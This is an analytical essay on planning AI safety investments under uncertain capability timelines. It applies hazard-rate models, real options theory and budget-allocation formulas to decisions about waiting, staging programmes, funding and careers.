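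Seven answers are far too few to show whether this spread reflects two camps, and the organisers themselves described the survey as fairly low-effort. Some of the spread came from the question's wording. One respondent who gave 40 per cent would have given about 65 per cent if the question had asked about working prototypes that were too expensive or unreliable for widespread use. Another thought the definition was too loose for any forecast.

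Experts can be divided without their combined forecast having two peaks. Suppose one forecaster's probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 2030 and another's follow an equally wide curve centred on 2045. A planner who trusts them equally can average the two curves. The average has two peaks only if the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so here each curve's standard deviation would have to be under 7.5 years. Forecasts this confident are rare. Ord cites a 2023 collection by Epoch AI in which every 80 per cent interval was at least 50 years wide. He also compares three forecasters with very different medians and finds that their curves overlap a great deal. He sees lasting disagreement between well-informed people as a reason for a broad distribution.

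A better reason to think in terms of two outcomes is that experts disagree about a fact nobody yet knows. Companies train models heavily on coding and other tasks with answers a computer can check. Wiblin asks how much this training improves their performance on slower, messier work, such as running a business. If it helps a lot, companies may only need more of the training they already do. If it helps little, they need a method nobody has found. A planner could be unsure which is true even if every expert agreed on the odds.

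### A model with an easy case and a hard case

Suppose the problem is easy with probability p and hard otherwise. If it is easy, the hazard rate is λ, and if it is hard, the hazard rate is a smaller number, μ. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance that t years pass without a crossing is e^(−λt). Two explanations then remain for t quiet years:

the problem is easy, and AI systems have not crossed yet: p·e^(−λt)

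the problem is hard, and AI systems have not crossed yet: (1−p)·e^(−μt)

By Bayes' rule, the planner's belief that the problem is easy is the first quantity as a share of the total:

p·e^(−λt) / [p·e^(−λt) + (1−p)·e^(−μt)]

The table uses p = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.05. Because λ and μ are instantaneous rates, λ = 0.5 gives a 39 per cent chance of a crossing within a year, and μ = 0.05 gives about 5 per cent.

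| Years without a crossing | Belief that the problem is easy | Hazard rate per year | Probability per year, as judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 39% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 29% | 18.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 14% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

The hazard rate in the table is the average of λ and μ, weighted by the planner's current belief. It falls because each quiet year is evidence for the hard case, even though the problem itself never gets harder. In Patel's argument, by contrast, the actual chance of success drops as growth in computing power slows. On that account alone, a quiet 2027 would give planners little reassurance, because the chance drops later.

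The last column shows the shape of the distribution. Its formula is p·λ·e^(−λt) + (1−p)·μ·e^(−μt). Both terms shrink as time passes, so the only peak is at the start, whatever values the planner chooses. The expected wait is 2 years in the easy case and 20 in the hard one, but the hard case spreads its probability so thinly that it adds a tail rather than a second peak. The median wait is 3.6 years and the mean is 11, and there is a 31 per cent chance that AI systems will still not have crossed after ten years.

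How much a planner learns from waiting depends heavily on λ, the hazard rate if the problem is easy. If λ is only 0.2, the planner's belief that the problem is easy falls to 43 per cent after two quiet years, instead of 29 per cent. The rate may also rise as AI speeds up research. If λ is 0.2 in the first year and 0.8 in the second, the belief is 46 per cent after one quiet year and 29 per cent after two.

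The formula also accounts only for the passage of time. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved earlier during 2026, even though the thresholds had not been crossed, because the METR results and progress in coding outweighed the months that passed without a crossing.

### What would produce a second peak?

A second peak appears only if the late route stays blocked for years and then opens. Suppose the hard problem has a hazard rate of zero for ten years and 0.05 afterwards, with the other numbers unchanged. The probability per year falls to about 0.2 per cent just before year ten, then jumps to 2.7 per cent.

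An international pause with a fixed end date could have this effect, as could a new kind of computing hardware that takes a decade to build. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause but assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecasts. Patel explains why the hazard rate should fall around 2030 but gives no reason for it to rise again later.

In the first few years, the delay makes little difference to what a planner should believe. With the delay, the belief that the problem is easy falls to 27 per cent after two years and 12 per cent after four, close to the 29 and 14 per cent in the table. In year eight, however, the hazard rate is about 6 per cent without a delay and about 1 per cent with one. A planner who wrongly expected a safe gap between two peaks might let an evaluation team go that year, when the yearly risk was still about seven times what they supposed. How fast the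 hazard rate falls, and how low, therefore matters more for planning than how many peaks the distribution has.

### Gradual arrival

Early arrival and a stall both assume that AI systems cross the threshold on a particular date. Patel doesn't expect continual learning to have such a date. In December 2025, he compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 from OpenAI showed to be powerful and developers have kept improving since. He predicted that companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He expects rivals to copy any early success quickly, and he expects each additional deployed copy of a model to learn less that is new. He thinks that by 2030 models will learn much better than they did in 2025, but that he will be saying they still lack something else.

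Models now make modest gains from keeping notes, which fits this account. The possibility that continual learning will arrive gradually therefore deserves substantial weight. Gradual arrival would make planning easier because safety staff could test their methods on the weak early versions, and a safety measure that came late would still be useful against the stronger ones.

But a gradual improvement in ability can still change the world abruptly. Wiblin attributes the coding agents of December 2025 to ordinary scaling. Their error rate per step fell until handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself, and within weeks tens of thousands of programmers were enthusiastic about them. Patel also expects a sharp change when models match the best office workers, who produce a disproportionate share of the value. Matching them could have an explosive effect after years of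 modest results.

If continual learning arrives gradually, a planner needs a separate date for each harm. Models could start picking up dangerous skills after their release tests long before any model can learn a job as well as a human employee does. A company that waited for human-level learning before retesting its models would be years late.

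## When is it worth waiting before committing money?

Waiting before an irreversible payment is worthwhile if the planner may learn something in the meantime that would change the decision. Economists developed real options theory to value that chance. Its best-known result is that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, a firm should wait until a project is worth about twice its cost. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI safety programmes depends on what planners learn while waiting. The money is hard to recover and the date of the capability threshold is very uncertain, which both seem to favour waiting, but planners may learn only that the threshold has not been reached yet.

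### Land, widgets and the value of news

The theory comes partly from conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded that an efficient policy will generally place some restrictions on activities that do lasting damage to nature. Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" that year. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) explained that someone who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Participants' choices in their experiment strongly supported this.

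Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. An owner can develop wild land later but can't restore developed land. Suppose that developing it later would be worth 10, and that keeping it wild would be worth either 0 or 16, with equal odds. A planner who decides on averages compares 10 with 8 and develops. A planner who will know the true figure before deciding expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 16 = 13. The difference of 3 is the quasi-option value, which is what the news is worth to someone who has kept the choice open. If W is the later value of wild land and D that of developed land, the quasi-option value is:

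E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

The value of learning before committing money is never negative, because a planner can always ignore the news and choose the option with the better average outcome. It is zero if no news comes, and Fisher stresses that postponing has value only because the planner learns by waiting.

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to firms, and Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10 per cent interest, building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen brings an expected $386 in today's money, even though the firm loses a year's sales.

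The gain from waiting is therefore $86. A firm that waited a year and learned nothing would make its $300 a year later, which is worth $273 today, so delay by itself costs $27 and the news must be worth about $114. The $114 is the quasi-option value used in conservation, and the $86 left after the cost of delay is Dixit and Pindyck's option value, used in business. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but they differ here. A planner needs the net figure, because news can be valuable and still not be worth waiting for. If the factory cost $600, for example, the firm should build at once, even though the news could still save it from a bad investment.

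### Why firms wait for twice the cost

The value of a real project keeps changing, so a firm needs to know how high it should rise before the firm stops waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked this out for a project whose value drifts up and down at random, and published the result in a 1986 journal article. In Pindyck's version, the firm should invest when the project's value reaches

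V* = β/(β − 1) × I

where β is the positive root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the present value of the finished project, and V* is the value at which the firm should invest.
- I is the cost of the project, which the firm can't recover.
- σ is the volatility of V, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes.
- r is the interest rate on a safe investment.
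- δ is the benefit the firm gives up for each year it doesn't have the project, as a share of V.

An option pays nothing while the firm holds it, so all of its return must come from a rise in its value. If F(V) is the value of the option, this requires ½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0. The function F = aV^β satisfies this condition when β solves the earlier equation for β. At V*, holding the option and investing must be equally good, so F(V*) = V* − I. The slopes must also match there, so F′(V*) = 1. Otherwise the firm would do better by investing at a slightly different value. Combining the two conditions at V* gives β(V* − I) = V*, which rearranges into the rule.

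Pindyck's standard case sets r and δ at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent. The middle term is then zero, so 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, or β² − β − 2 = 0, whose positive root is β = 2. This gives V* = 2I. A firm should therefore wait if a project is worth exactly what it costs, and the right to build it later is worth a quarter of that cost.

The hurdle moves a good deal with the assumptions, as the table shows for r = 4 per cent.

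| Volatility (σ) | Benefit given up per year (δ) | β | Value needed before investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.42 times cost |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 times cost |
| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.76 times cost |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 times cost |

Volatility raises the hurdle for investing because a firm that waits can profit if the project's value rises and decline to invest if it falls. A larger δ lowers the hurdle because the firm gives up more by waiting. Pindyck notes that when δ is very large, the only choices are to invest now or never.

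McDonald and Siegel also considered investment opportunities that can vanish suddenly, as when a rival launches a better product. The firm then adds the yearly rate of such events to its discount rate. At a rate of 20 per cent, with the standard case otherwise unchanged, β rises to 4 and the hurdle falls to 1.33 times cost. Crossing a capability threshold can likewise wipe out the value of a safety programme that hasn't started, so even the standard theory gives a safety planner less reason to wait. Competition further reduces the value of waiting, as Tan (2026) notes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* for races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

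### When the only news is silence

The widget firm waits because the price may rise. Suppose a safety programme costs 60, works as soon as the planner pays for it, and prevents harm worth 100 when AI systems cross the threshold. The programme is worth nothing if the planner pays after the crossing. Until then, the planner's only news is that the threshold has not been crossed.

Take the earlier model with an easy case (hazard rate λ) and a hard case (hazard rate μ). A benefit of 100 that arrives at hazard rate λ is worth 100 × λ/(λ + r) today, because the planner discounts it over the wait. If q is the planner's current belief that the problem is easy, the programme is worth

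V = 100 × [q × λ/(λ + r) + (1 − q) × μ/(μ + r)]

With λ = 0.5, μ = 0.05 and r = 5 per cent, the programme is worth 91 in the easy case and 50 in the hard one. Each quiet year lowers q, which reduces V from 91 towards 50.

The planner should therefore buy now or never. If V is below the cost today, it will still be below the cost after any number of quiet years, so the planner never buys. If V is above the cost today, buying in year t gains at most V(t) − 60, which is no more than the gain from buying today. The planner would also receive that gain later, and only if the crossing hasn't happened by then.

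| Quiet years before buying | Belief that the problem is easy | Value of the programme then | Expected gain, seen from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 39% | 65.9 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 29% | 61.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 14% | 55.8 | −1.6 |

A planner who used the rule for firms would wait until the programme was worth 120. It can never be worth more than 100, so the planner would never invest and would forgo an expected gain of 10.5.

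The proof assumes a constant hazard rate within each case. If the planner knows that the danger is low now and will rise later, waiting can be better. A year's delay saves 3 in interest (5 per cent of 60) but risks losing the net benefit of 40 if the crossing comes that year. The saving equals the expected loss at a hazard rate of 7.5 per cent. A planner who is confident that the rate will stay below this for some years should wait until the rate approaches it. A steep fall in the programme's price could also justify delay.

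With these numbers, if the programme's lead time is longer than about 16 months, silence raises its value instead of lowering it. A programme that needs two years to become ready will often be late in the easy case, so its value there drops from 91 to 30. In the hard case it drops only from 50 to 41. Silence raises the programme's overall value because it suggests that the programme will be ready in time. A planner facing a cost of 38 would decline today, when the programme is worth 36, but could justify buying it after just over two quiet years. Silence changes the decision only when the programme's value is close to its cost, and at a cost of 30 the planner should still buy today.

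### What a warning is worth

In practice, planners can learn from warnings as well as from the absence of news, as METR's findings at Anthropic showed. Waiting is worth more when such warnings are likely to come early enough to act on.

The payoffs below are invented. They are net of costs, in arbitrary units, and p is the chance of early arrival.

| Plan | Early arrival | Stall | Expected value at p = 10% | At p = 30% | At p = 50% |
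|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | 20 | −6 | −3.4 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Small core team with the right to expand | 15 | −3 | −1.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Wait, then rush | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The expected values are 26p − 6 for the full programme, 18p − 3 for the core team and 3p for waiting. Waiting is best when p is below 20 per cent, the core team is best between 20 and 37.5 per cent, and the full programme is best above that. At 30 per cent, the core team has an expected value of 2.4. Without that option, the planner's best choice would be the full programme, with an expected value of 1.8, so being able to start small adds 0.6.

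Waiting scores only 3 after an early arrival because a rush usually starts too late. If a rush that starts in time is worth 15 and a fifth of early arrivals give enough warning, the expected payoff is 15 × 0.2 = 3. If three-fifths gave enough warning, the payoff would be 9 and waiting would be best up to p = 0.33, assuming better warnings didn't also help the core team. In practice they would, so 0.33 is probably too high.

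The amount of warning a measure needs depends on its lead time. Suppose the interval between a warning and the capability's arrival averages one year, and the chance that it lasts at least L years is e^(−L). A measure that takes six months would then be ready in time in 61 per cent of cases, one that takes 1.6 years in 20 per cent, and one that takes three years in only 5 per cent. A company that can bring in an auditor within months can therefore wait for evidence more safely than a funder of doctorates can. Spending money to shorten a lead time, for instance by agreeing the auditor's contract and access in advance, makes later waiting safer.

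Quiet years can also change which plan is best. In the two-case model, the chance of a crossing within the next four years is 52 per cent at the start, 28 per cent after four quiet years and 20 per cent after eight. If "early" means within four years and the payoffs stay the same, a planner starting from scratch would choose the full programme at first and the core team after four quiet years. Waiting would become as good as the core team only after about eight quiet years.

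### Which loss is irreversible?

Applying the theory to safety budgets partly reverses its original use. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the irreversible step was damaging nature, and restraint kept the choice open. The closest parallel in AI is developing or releasing a dangerous system. If early safety work prevents irreversible harm, spending on it preserves later choices, and the irreversibility effect becomes a reason to spend sooner.

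Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that the best initial investment is smaller than it would be for a reversible policy if a planner may be unable to reduce the policy later, and larger if the planner may be unable to increase it later. When both are possible, the best initial investment can be either smaller or larger. Safety spending usually has both problems, since a funder can recover neither the money nor the time, though the money is normally the smaller loss.

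Expected scientific progress can also favour acting early. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, and showed that the prospect of better information about the damage can lead to earlier prevention. Uncertainty generally discourages investment, but Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that some increases in uncertainty encourage it when a project takes long enough to build. A planner who waits for good news before starting a long project may miss much of the benefit.

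### Options that require spending now

Deferral is only one kind of real option. The others usually require the planner to spend something first.

| Option | What the planner can do later | Example of a safety investment |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | Begin when more is known | A government postpones buying chips for a testing centre until it knows how large the models will be |
| Stage | Continue or stop after each step | A funder pays for a three-month trial of a monitoring method before paying for a full study |
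| Expand | Enlarge something that works | A company keeps five evaluators and a contract for twenty more at short notice |
| Switch | Put the same resource to another use | A research institute hires engineers who can test either computer use or continual learning |
| Abandon | Stop and save the remaining cost | A funder plans a five-year grant that it can end after any year |

Funding in stages suits projects that take a long time to complete. Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* models projects that earn nothing until they are finished but let the firm adjust its spending as information arrives. It finds that ordinary investment appraisal is an inadequate guide to such projects because it treats the spending pattern as fixed. A funder who asks only whether a five-year research agenda is worth its full price makes the same mistake, because the first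 year may be worth funding on its own if it shows whether to fund the other four.

In separate work, Pindyck distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. The prices of labour and materials change whether or not the firm builds, so it can learn about them by waiting. But it learns how much time, effort and material the project needs only as the work proceeds. This second kind of uncertainty is common in safety research, and it is a reason to start small rather than wait. For example, researchers have to try a new monitoring method to learn whether it catches a misbehaving agent.

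These options have drawbacks that don't appear in the budget. A good researcher may not leave a permanent job for a grant that the funder can cancel every year. Staff hired to be adaptable may know less about the problem that turns out to matter. In the invented example, choosing the core team over the full programme gives up 5 units if the capability arrives early and loses 3 fewer if it stalls.

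### A planner who learns only by investing

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the AI economy, shows how different the advice can be when waiting brings no information. It simulates a planner who divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. In the basic version, the planner already knows how much computing power it will take to automate each share of human tasks. An optional setting makes the planner unsure of this.

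The planner begins with several possible curves relating training compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. The curves are identical at first, then all but one level off before full automation, each at its own ceiling. The planner can tell them apart only by training a model large enough to pass the point where they separate. After training each larger model, the planner discards the curves that don't fit the result and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add to one.

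Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, ran the model with a 50 per cent chance that automation stops permanently at 30 per cent of tasks. The planner in the model still invested in AI without waiting, but first-year investment fell from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. The simulation also assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, but that assumption alone barely changed first-year investment, so uncertainty explains most of the fall.

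These percentages are far above actual AI investment, and Potlogea and Ho intend the model to give qualitative insights rather than precise predictions. *GATE* also covers investment in AI, not in safety, and has no category for catastrophic harm. It can't show what a planner loses by being wrong about a stall, because the true curve always reaches full automation and a planner who keeps investing eventually finds that the optimistic curve was right. The reason for the planner's behaviour still applies to safety planning, though. When investment is the only source of evidence, doubt justifies a smaller start, but a planner who holds back entirely gets no new evidence.

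### Can planners use the theory at all?

The formula for firms relies on a market that doesn't exist for safety work. Pindyck derives it by combining the option with an opposite position in an asset whose price moves exactly with the project's value. This removes the risk, so the firm can discount at the risk-free interest rate. An oil company can come close to this with oil futures, but nobody trades an asset that tracks the value of an evaluation team. Shares in AI companies might rise if key capabilities arrive early, but they also move with interest rates, competition and many other factors.

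Without such an asset, a planner can still solve the problem by dynamic programming, which means working out the best decision at each point given the best decisions afterwards. The equation keeps its form, but the planner chooses a discount rate to replace r. Pindyck concedes that there is then no theory for determining the correct rate. For a project whose value has no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent, raising the discount rate from 2 to 8 per cent lowers the hurdle from 2.62 to 1.64 times cost.

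The volatility estimate is even less reliable. McDonald and Siegel support their figures by citing the stock market, where the standard deviation of returns is about 20 per cent a year. A safety programme has no price history, and its value may jump after one test result rather than change gradually. Since the hurdle rises from 1.42 to 2.76 times cost as volatility goes from 10 to 30 per cent, a planner could justify almost any decision by choosing a volatility in that range.

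Both objections rule out using the β formula to calculate safety budgets, but they weaken the reasoning behind it much less. The now-or-never proof requires neither a market nor a volatility estimate, and it holds at any positive discount rate. Comparing plans at different values of p also needs neither, because the planner only has to judge whether early arrival is more or less likely than a break-even figure.

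That comparison still depends on the payoffs. People disagree about those more than about interest rates, and more precise forecasts would not settle the disagreement. If all the early-arrival payoffs in the invented example were ten times larger, waiting would be best only if the chance of early arrival were below 2.4 per cent, and the full programme would be best above 5.7 per cent. Someone who thinks safety work could prevent a catastrophe will therefore almost never find waiting attractive, while someone who expects costly but recoverable accidents often will.

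Planners can use "keeping our options open" to excuse any delay. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often gradually reduces an action's benefits and sometimes means missing the chance to act. Waiting can be better than acting now only if the planner expects to decide with better information later or expects the action to become more beneficial. The OECD's guidance on quasi-option value likewise requires an opportunity to learn, in addition to uncertainty and irreversibility. Ord doubts that the uncertainty about AI timing will resolve until events are upon us, which would leave little opportunity to learn by waiting.

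The theory implies that anyone who proposes postponing a grant or a law should be able to say what evidence they expect, roughly when it will come, and which result would change the decision. A funder who postpones a fellowship programme to wait for clearer evidence should also check that fellows recruited afterwards could finish their training before AI reaches the capability threshold.

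## When does it pay to bet on one outcome?

A planner who has decided not to wait still has to choose which outcome to prepare for. The choice depends on both how likely each outcome is and how much good the work would do in it. If a stall is twice as likely as early arrival, but a year's work would achieve three times as much in an early arrival, the year is better spent on early arrival. An outcome's leverage is the good that an extra unit of effort does if that outcome happens. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have focused far more on which dates are likely than on where they can have more impact.

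### Splitting a budget

Let p be the chance of early arrival, a the leverage of work on early arrival, and b the leverage of work on a stall. The planner spends a share s of the budget on early arrival and the rest on the stall.

If every dollar does as much good as the last, the expected value is p·a·s + (1−p)·b·(1−s). This is a straight line in s, so the best plan puts the whole budget into the outcome with the larger product of probability and leverage. With p = 0.3, a = 2 and b = 1, the products are 0.6 for early arrival and 0.7 for the stall, so the stall gets everything. If p rises to 0.34, the products become 0.68 and 0.66 and the whole budget moves to early arrival, even though few AI forecasts are accurate to four percentage points.

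Returns usually diminish, however. If they are logarithmic, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, and the expected value is

p·a·ln(s) + (1−p)·b·ln(1−s)

The planner does best when the last dollar achieves as much on one side as on the other, so that p·a/s = (1−p)·b/(1−s). Solving for s gives

s = p·a / [p·a + (1−p)·b]

With the same numbers, early arrival gets 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46 per cent, of the budget. Raising p to 0.34 increases that share only to 51 per cent. In this version, a and b measure the value of doubling effort rather than the value of a dollar.

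The formula also gives the loss from a wrong split. The table expresses each loss as the cut in the total budget that would do the same harm if the money were split perfectly.

| Share spent on early arrival | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6% |
| 46% | none |
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 90% | 45% |

Small errors do almost no harm, so rough estimates of p, a and b are good enough unless they lead to a very lopsided split. A planner who can't give even a rough p needs another rule, such as minimizing the largest possible regret.

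Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why returns in a research field are often roughly logarithmic. A field contains many separate problems of widely varying difficulty. If about as many need between 10 and 100 days of work as need between 100 and 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort solves about the same number of additional problems. This reasoning depends on hard problems being no more valuable than easy ones and on no single discovery dwarfing the rest. Cotton-Barratt warns that it can fail near the beginning or end of a field. For example, an early team may need a minimum size before it achieves anything, so a funder who can afford only one full team should fund it rather than two half-sized teams.

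The formula gives the best split for the whole field, so a funder's best choice also depends on what others spend. Suppose others already spend 60 on early arrival and 40 on a stall, and a new funder has 10. The best early share of the combined 110 is 46 per cent, or about 51. Early arrival already has 60, so the new funder should give all 10 to work on a stall. A funder can therefore have good reason to bet its entire budget on one outcome even if it thinks the field should divide its money almost evenly.

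### Reasons to prepare for early arrival

If AI systems cross the threshold soon, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each of them matters more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, estimated the size of this effect by comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the five decades after that. In the median estimates from colleagues at the institute, the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one. But the lowest estimates multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153, so the result shows only that neglect can outweigh a low probability.

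A similar calculation works for a crossing in either year 2 or year 14. If the total safety work done to date grows by 10 per cent a year, it will be 3.1 times as large in year 14 as in year 2, and if it grows by 25 per cent a year, it will be 14.6 times as large. With a 30 per cent chance of early arrival, and everything else equal, extra work on early arrival is then worth between 1.3 and 6.2 times as much as extra work on a stall. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives these growth rates as the historical range for the effective altruism community, from which AI safety has drawn many of its researchers and donors.

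This argument is stronger for researchers than for donors. Forethought expects a shortage of talent rather than money if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, because new projects could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars that quickly. Another large donation may then go unspent, while experienced researchers who can start today would be hard to find.

The near future is also easier to predict. If AI arrives in 2028, today's leading companies and methods will probably still matter. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that by 2035 a burst bubble may have removed the current leaders, and export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Nine years ago there were no large language models. This advantage is limited because even short-term forecasts go wrong, as they did with the coding agents of December 2025. Cotton-Barratt collected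 estimates of relevance that ranged from 0.5 to 3, so at least one colleague thought that current work would suit the later problem better.

Even if most of the danger lies in early arrival, when the world is least prepared, a planner deciding whether to bet on early arrival also needs to know how much of the danger extra work can remove. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. An extra unit of effort then helps most when the chance is 50 per cent, and only 36 per cent as much when it is 10 or 90 per cent. Two planners can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous but disagree about where effort helps more. A planner who puts the chance of avoiding disaster at 50 per cent after early arrival and 90 per cent after a stall would expect extra effort to help 2.8 times as much in early arrival. A more pessimistic planner, who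 puts the chances at 10 and 50 per cent, would expect it to help 2.8 times as much in a stall.

The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought note on leverage, each estimated the chance that it would be very good. Taylor multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values and avoiding later failures of moral reflection and bargaining. The result was 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21 if AI research is fully automated by 2027, and 0.27 for 2035. On those figures, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by 29 per cent more than work aimed at 2035 to do equal good. On MacAskill's figures, it has to reduce the risk by 54 per cent more. They think experienced researchers can plausibly meet this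 requirement but are less convinced that funders can, so they advise funders to concentrate on dates nearer 2035. They also acknowledge that estimates made on a different day could easily have put the most valuable future in 2027.

The remaining argument for betting on early arrival is that a planner who does so mistakenly still has time to change course, unlike one who mistakenly bets on a stall. Suppose 500 researchers face a crossing in year 2 or year 14. If all of them work on early arrival first, it gets 1,000 researcher-years, and if the crossing doesn't come, they still have 6,000 for the later date. This is the most persuasive of the four arguments, but it applies only to work that can wait. Some work can't because it takes many years, such as building a strong AI safety field in China or supporting a candidate for state office who may later reach a national one. Betting on early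 arrival can also damage safety advocates' credibility if progress stalls. If they become known for a date that passes without incident, officials may not listen when the danger does approach.

### Reasons to prepare for a stall

Some projects keep growing for years. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord cites it as an example of how valuable slow projects can be, but it succeeded, and many organisations founded with similar hopes never grow.

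Compounding can cancel the advantage of neglected work. Cotton-Barratt also built a model in which people who enlarge the field by 1 per cent today leave it 1 per cent larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1 per cent is worth the same in a small field as in a large one, so future crowding in the late case no longer matters. The early case was still only 0.22 times as likely as the late one, but it had received a third as much past work, so a unit of new work enlarged it by three times the percentage. Work on the early case was therefore worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on the late case, which makes late-case work about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

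Which model is more accurate depends on whether today's researchers and donors cause the field's later growth. Recent figures suggest that they cause only part of it. AI safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. A known safety organisation or funder was involved in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 examined for 2026. The count misses some connections, and earlier safety work may have inspired many of the other researchers. Still, AI progress probably attracted a good number of them, and they would have come without a recruitment programme. A funder who assumes that every recruit brings in more will therefore overvalue recruitment.

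The need to do some research in sequence is a better reason to start a long project early. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that key capabilities arrive early. Unfinished research may also be useful, since capable AI systems could continue it. But Ord's advice about the order of work is partly out of date, because it covered the decade that ended in 2024. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord recommended that people spend more of that decade on setting priorities, improving their own abilities and expanding the field, and turn more to research on specific risks afterwards.

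The hope of better political conditions is the weakest reason to favour a stall. A later government may take AI risk more seriously, and Ord thinks double-digit unemployment by 2035 could make voters feel strongly about AI. However, the companies' auditing agreement with the current White House suggests that present conditions are better than this argument assumes. Safety researchers may also have less influence by then. Many now work at the leading companies or know people who do, and Forethought expects them to have less access if governments take over AI projects or China takes the lead. It considers China and the United States about equally likely to be ahead if fully automated AI research doesn't arrive until 2045.

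### A student's choice

The case for betting on a stall looks strongest in career decisions. Suppose a first-year student can either rush into technical safety research or stay at university, build deeper skills and help the field grow. The payoffs in this example are invented.

| Path | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Rush into research | 5 | 2 |
| Build skills first | 0 | 50 |

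At even odds, rushing has an expected payoff of 3.5 and building skills 25. If p is the probability of short timelines, rushing is better only when

5p + 2(1−p) > 50(1−p)

which requires p to exceed 48/53, or about 91 per cent. Hardly anyone can justify such confidence, so the student seems to have an easy decision.

The decision is easy because the slow path is assumed to achieve 50. Slow careers often achieve less than hoped, and if only one in five achieves 50 while the others achieve nothing, the average is 10 and the break-even falls to 62 per cent. If the student also has unusual skills and could achieve 20 by rushing, it falls to 29 per cent. Both changes are at least as believable as the original numbers. In general, the break-even is the slow path's advantage in medium timelines divided by the sum of that advantage and the fast path's advantage in short timelines. The student should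 therefore spend more effort estimating these two advantages, perhaps by asking what people ten years older have achieved, than refining a forecast of AI.

The payoffs also depend on what other people choose. If every student built skills first, almost no newcomers would be working on early arrival, and the first to do so would probably achieve more than 5. Payoffs also differ from person to person, so two people with the same forecast can both be right to make opposite bets. A senior engineer at an AI company, for example, already has the skills and access that the student would spend years acquiring.

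### Is the safety field already betting on early arrival?

In an essay for Forethought, Ord suspects that some AI safety specialists are betting on early arrival. This suspicion rests mainly on an impression that appeals for work on very short timelines are much more common than appeals for work on long ones, and Ord admits to being unsure because nobody has a full picture of the work. Ord says the field probably underrates projects that take five years or more, and recommends a mixed portfolio that includes new research fields, books, doctorates and foundational research. Ord also advises people to rely less on plans tailored to today's companies and politicians.

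The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, hedges by its own account. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and growing the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different dates, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The head of the programme thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

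Its large grants fit that description fairly well. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Such organisations can produce results soon and could last through a stall. But shorter timelines are one of the stated reasons for the faster spending, and a funder can describe almost any durable organisation as useful in both outcomes.

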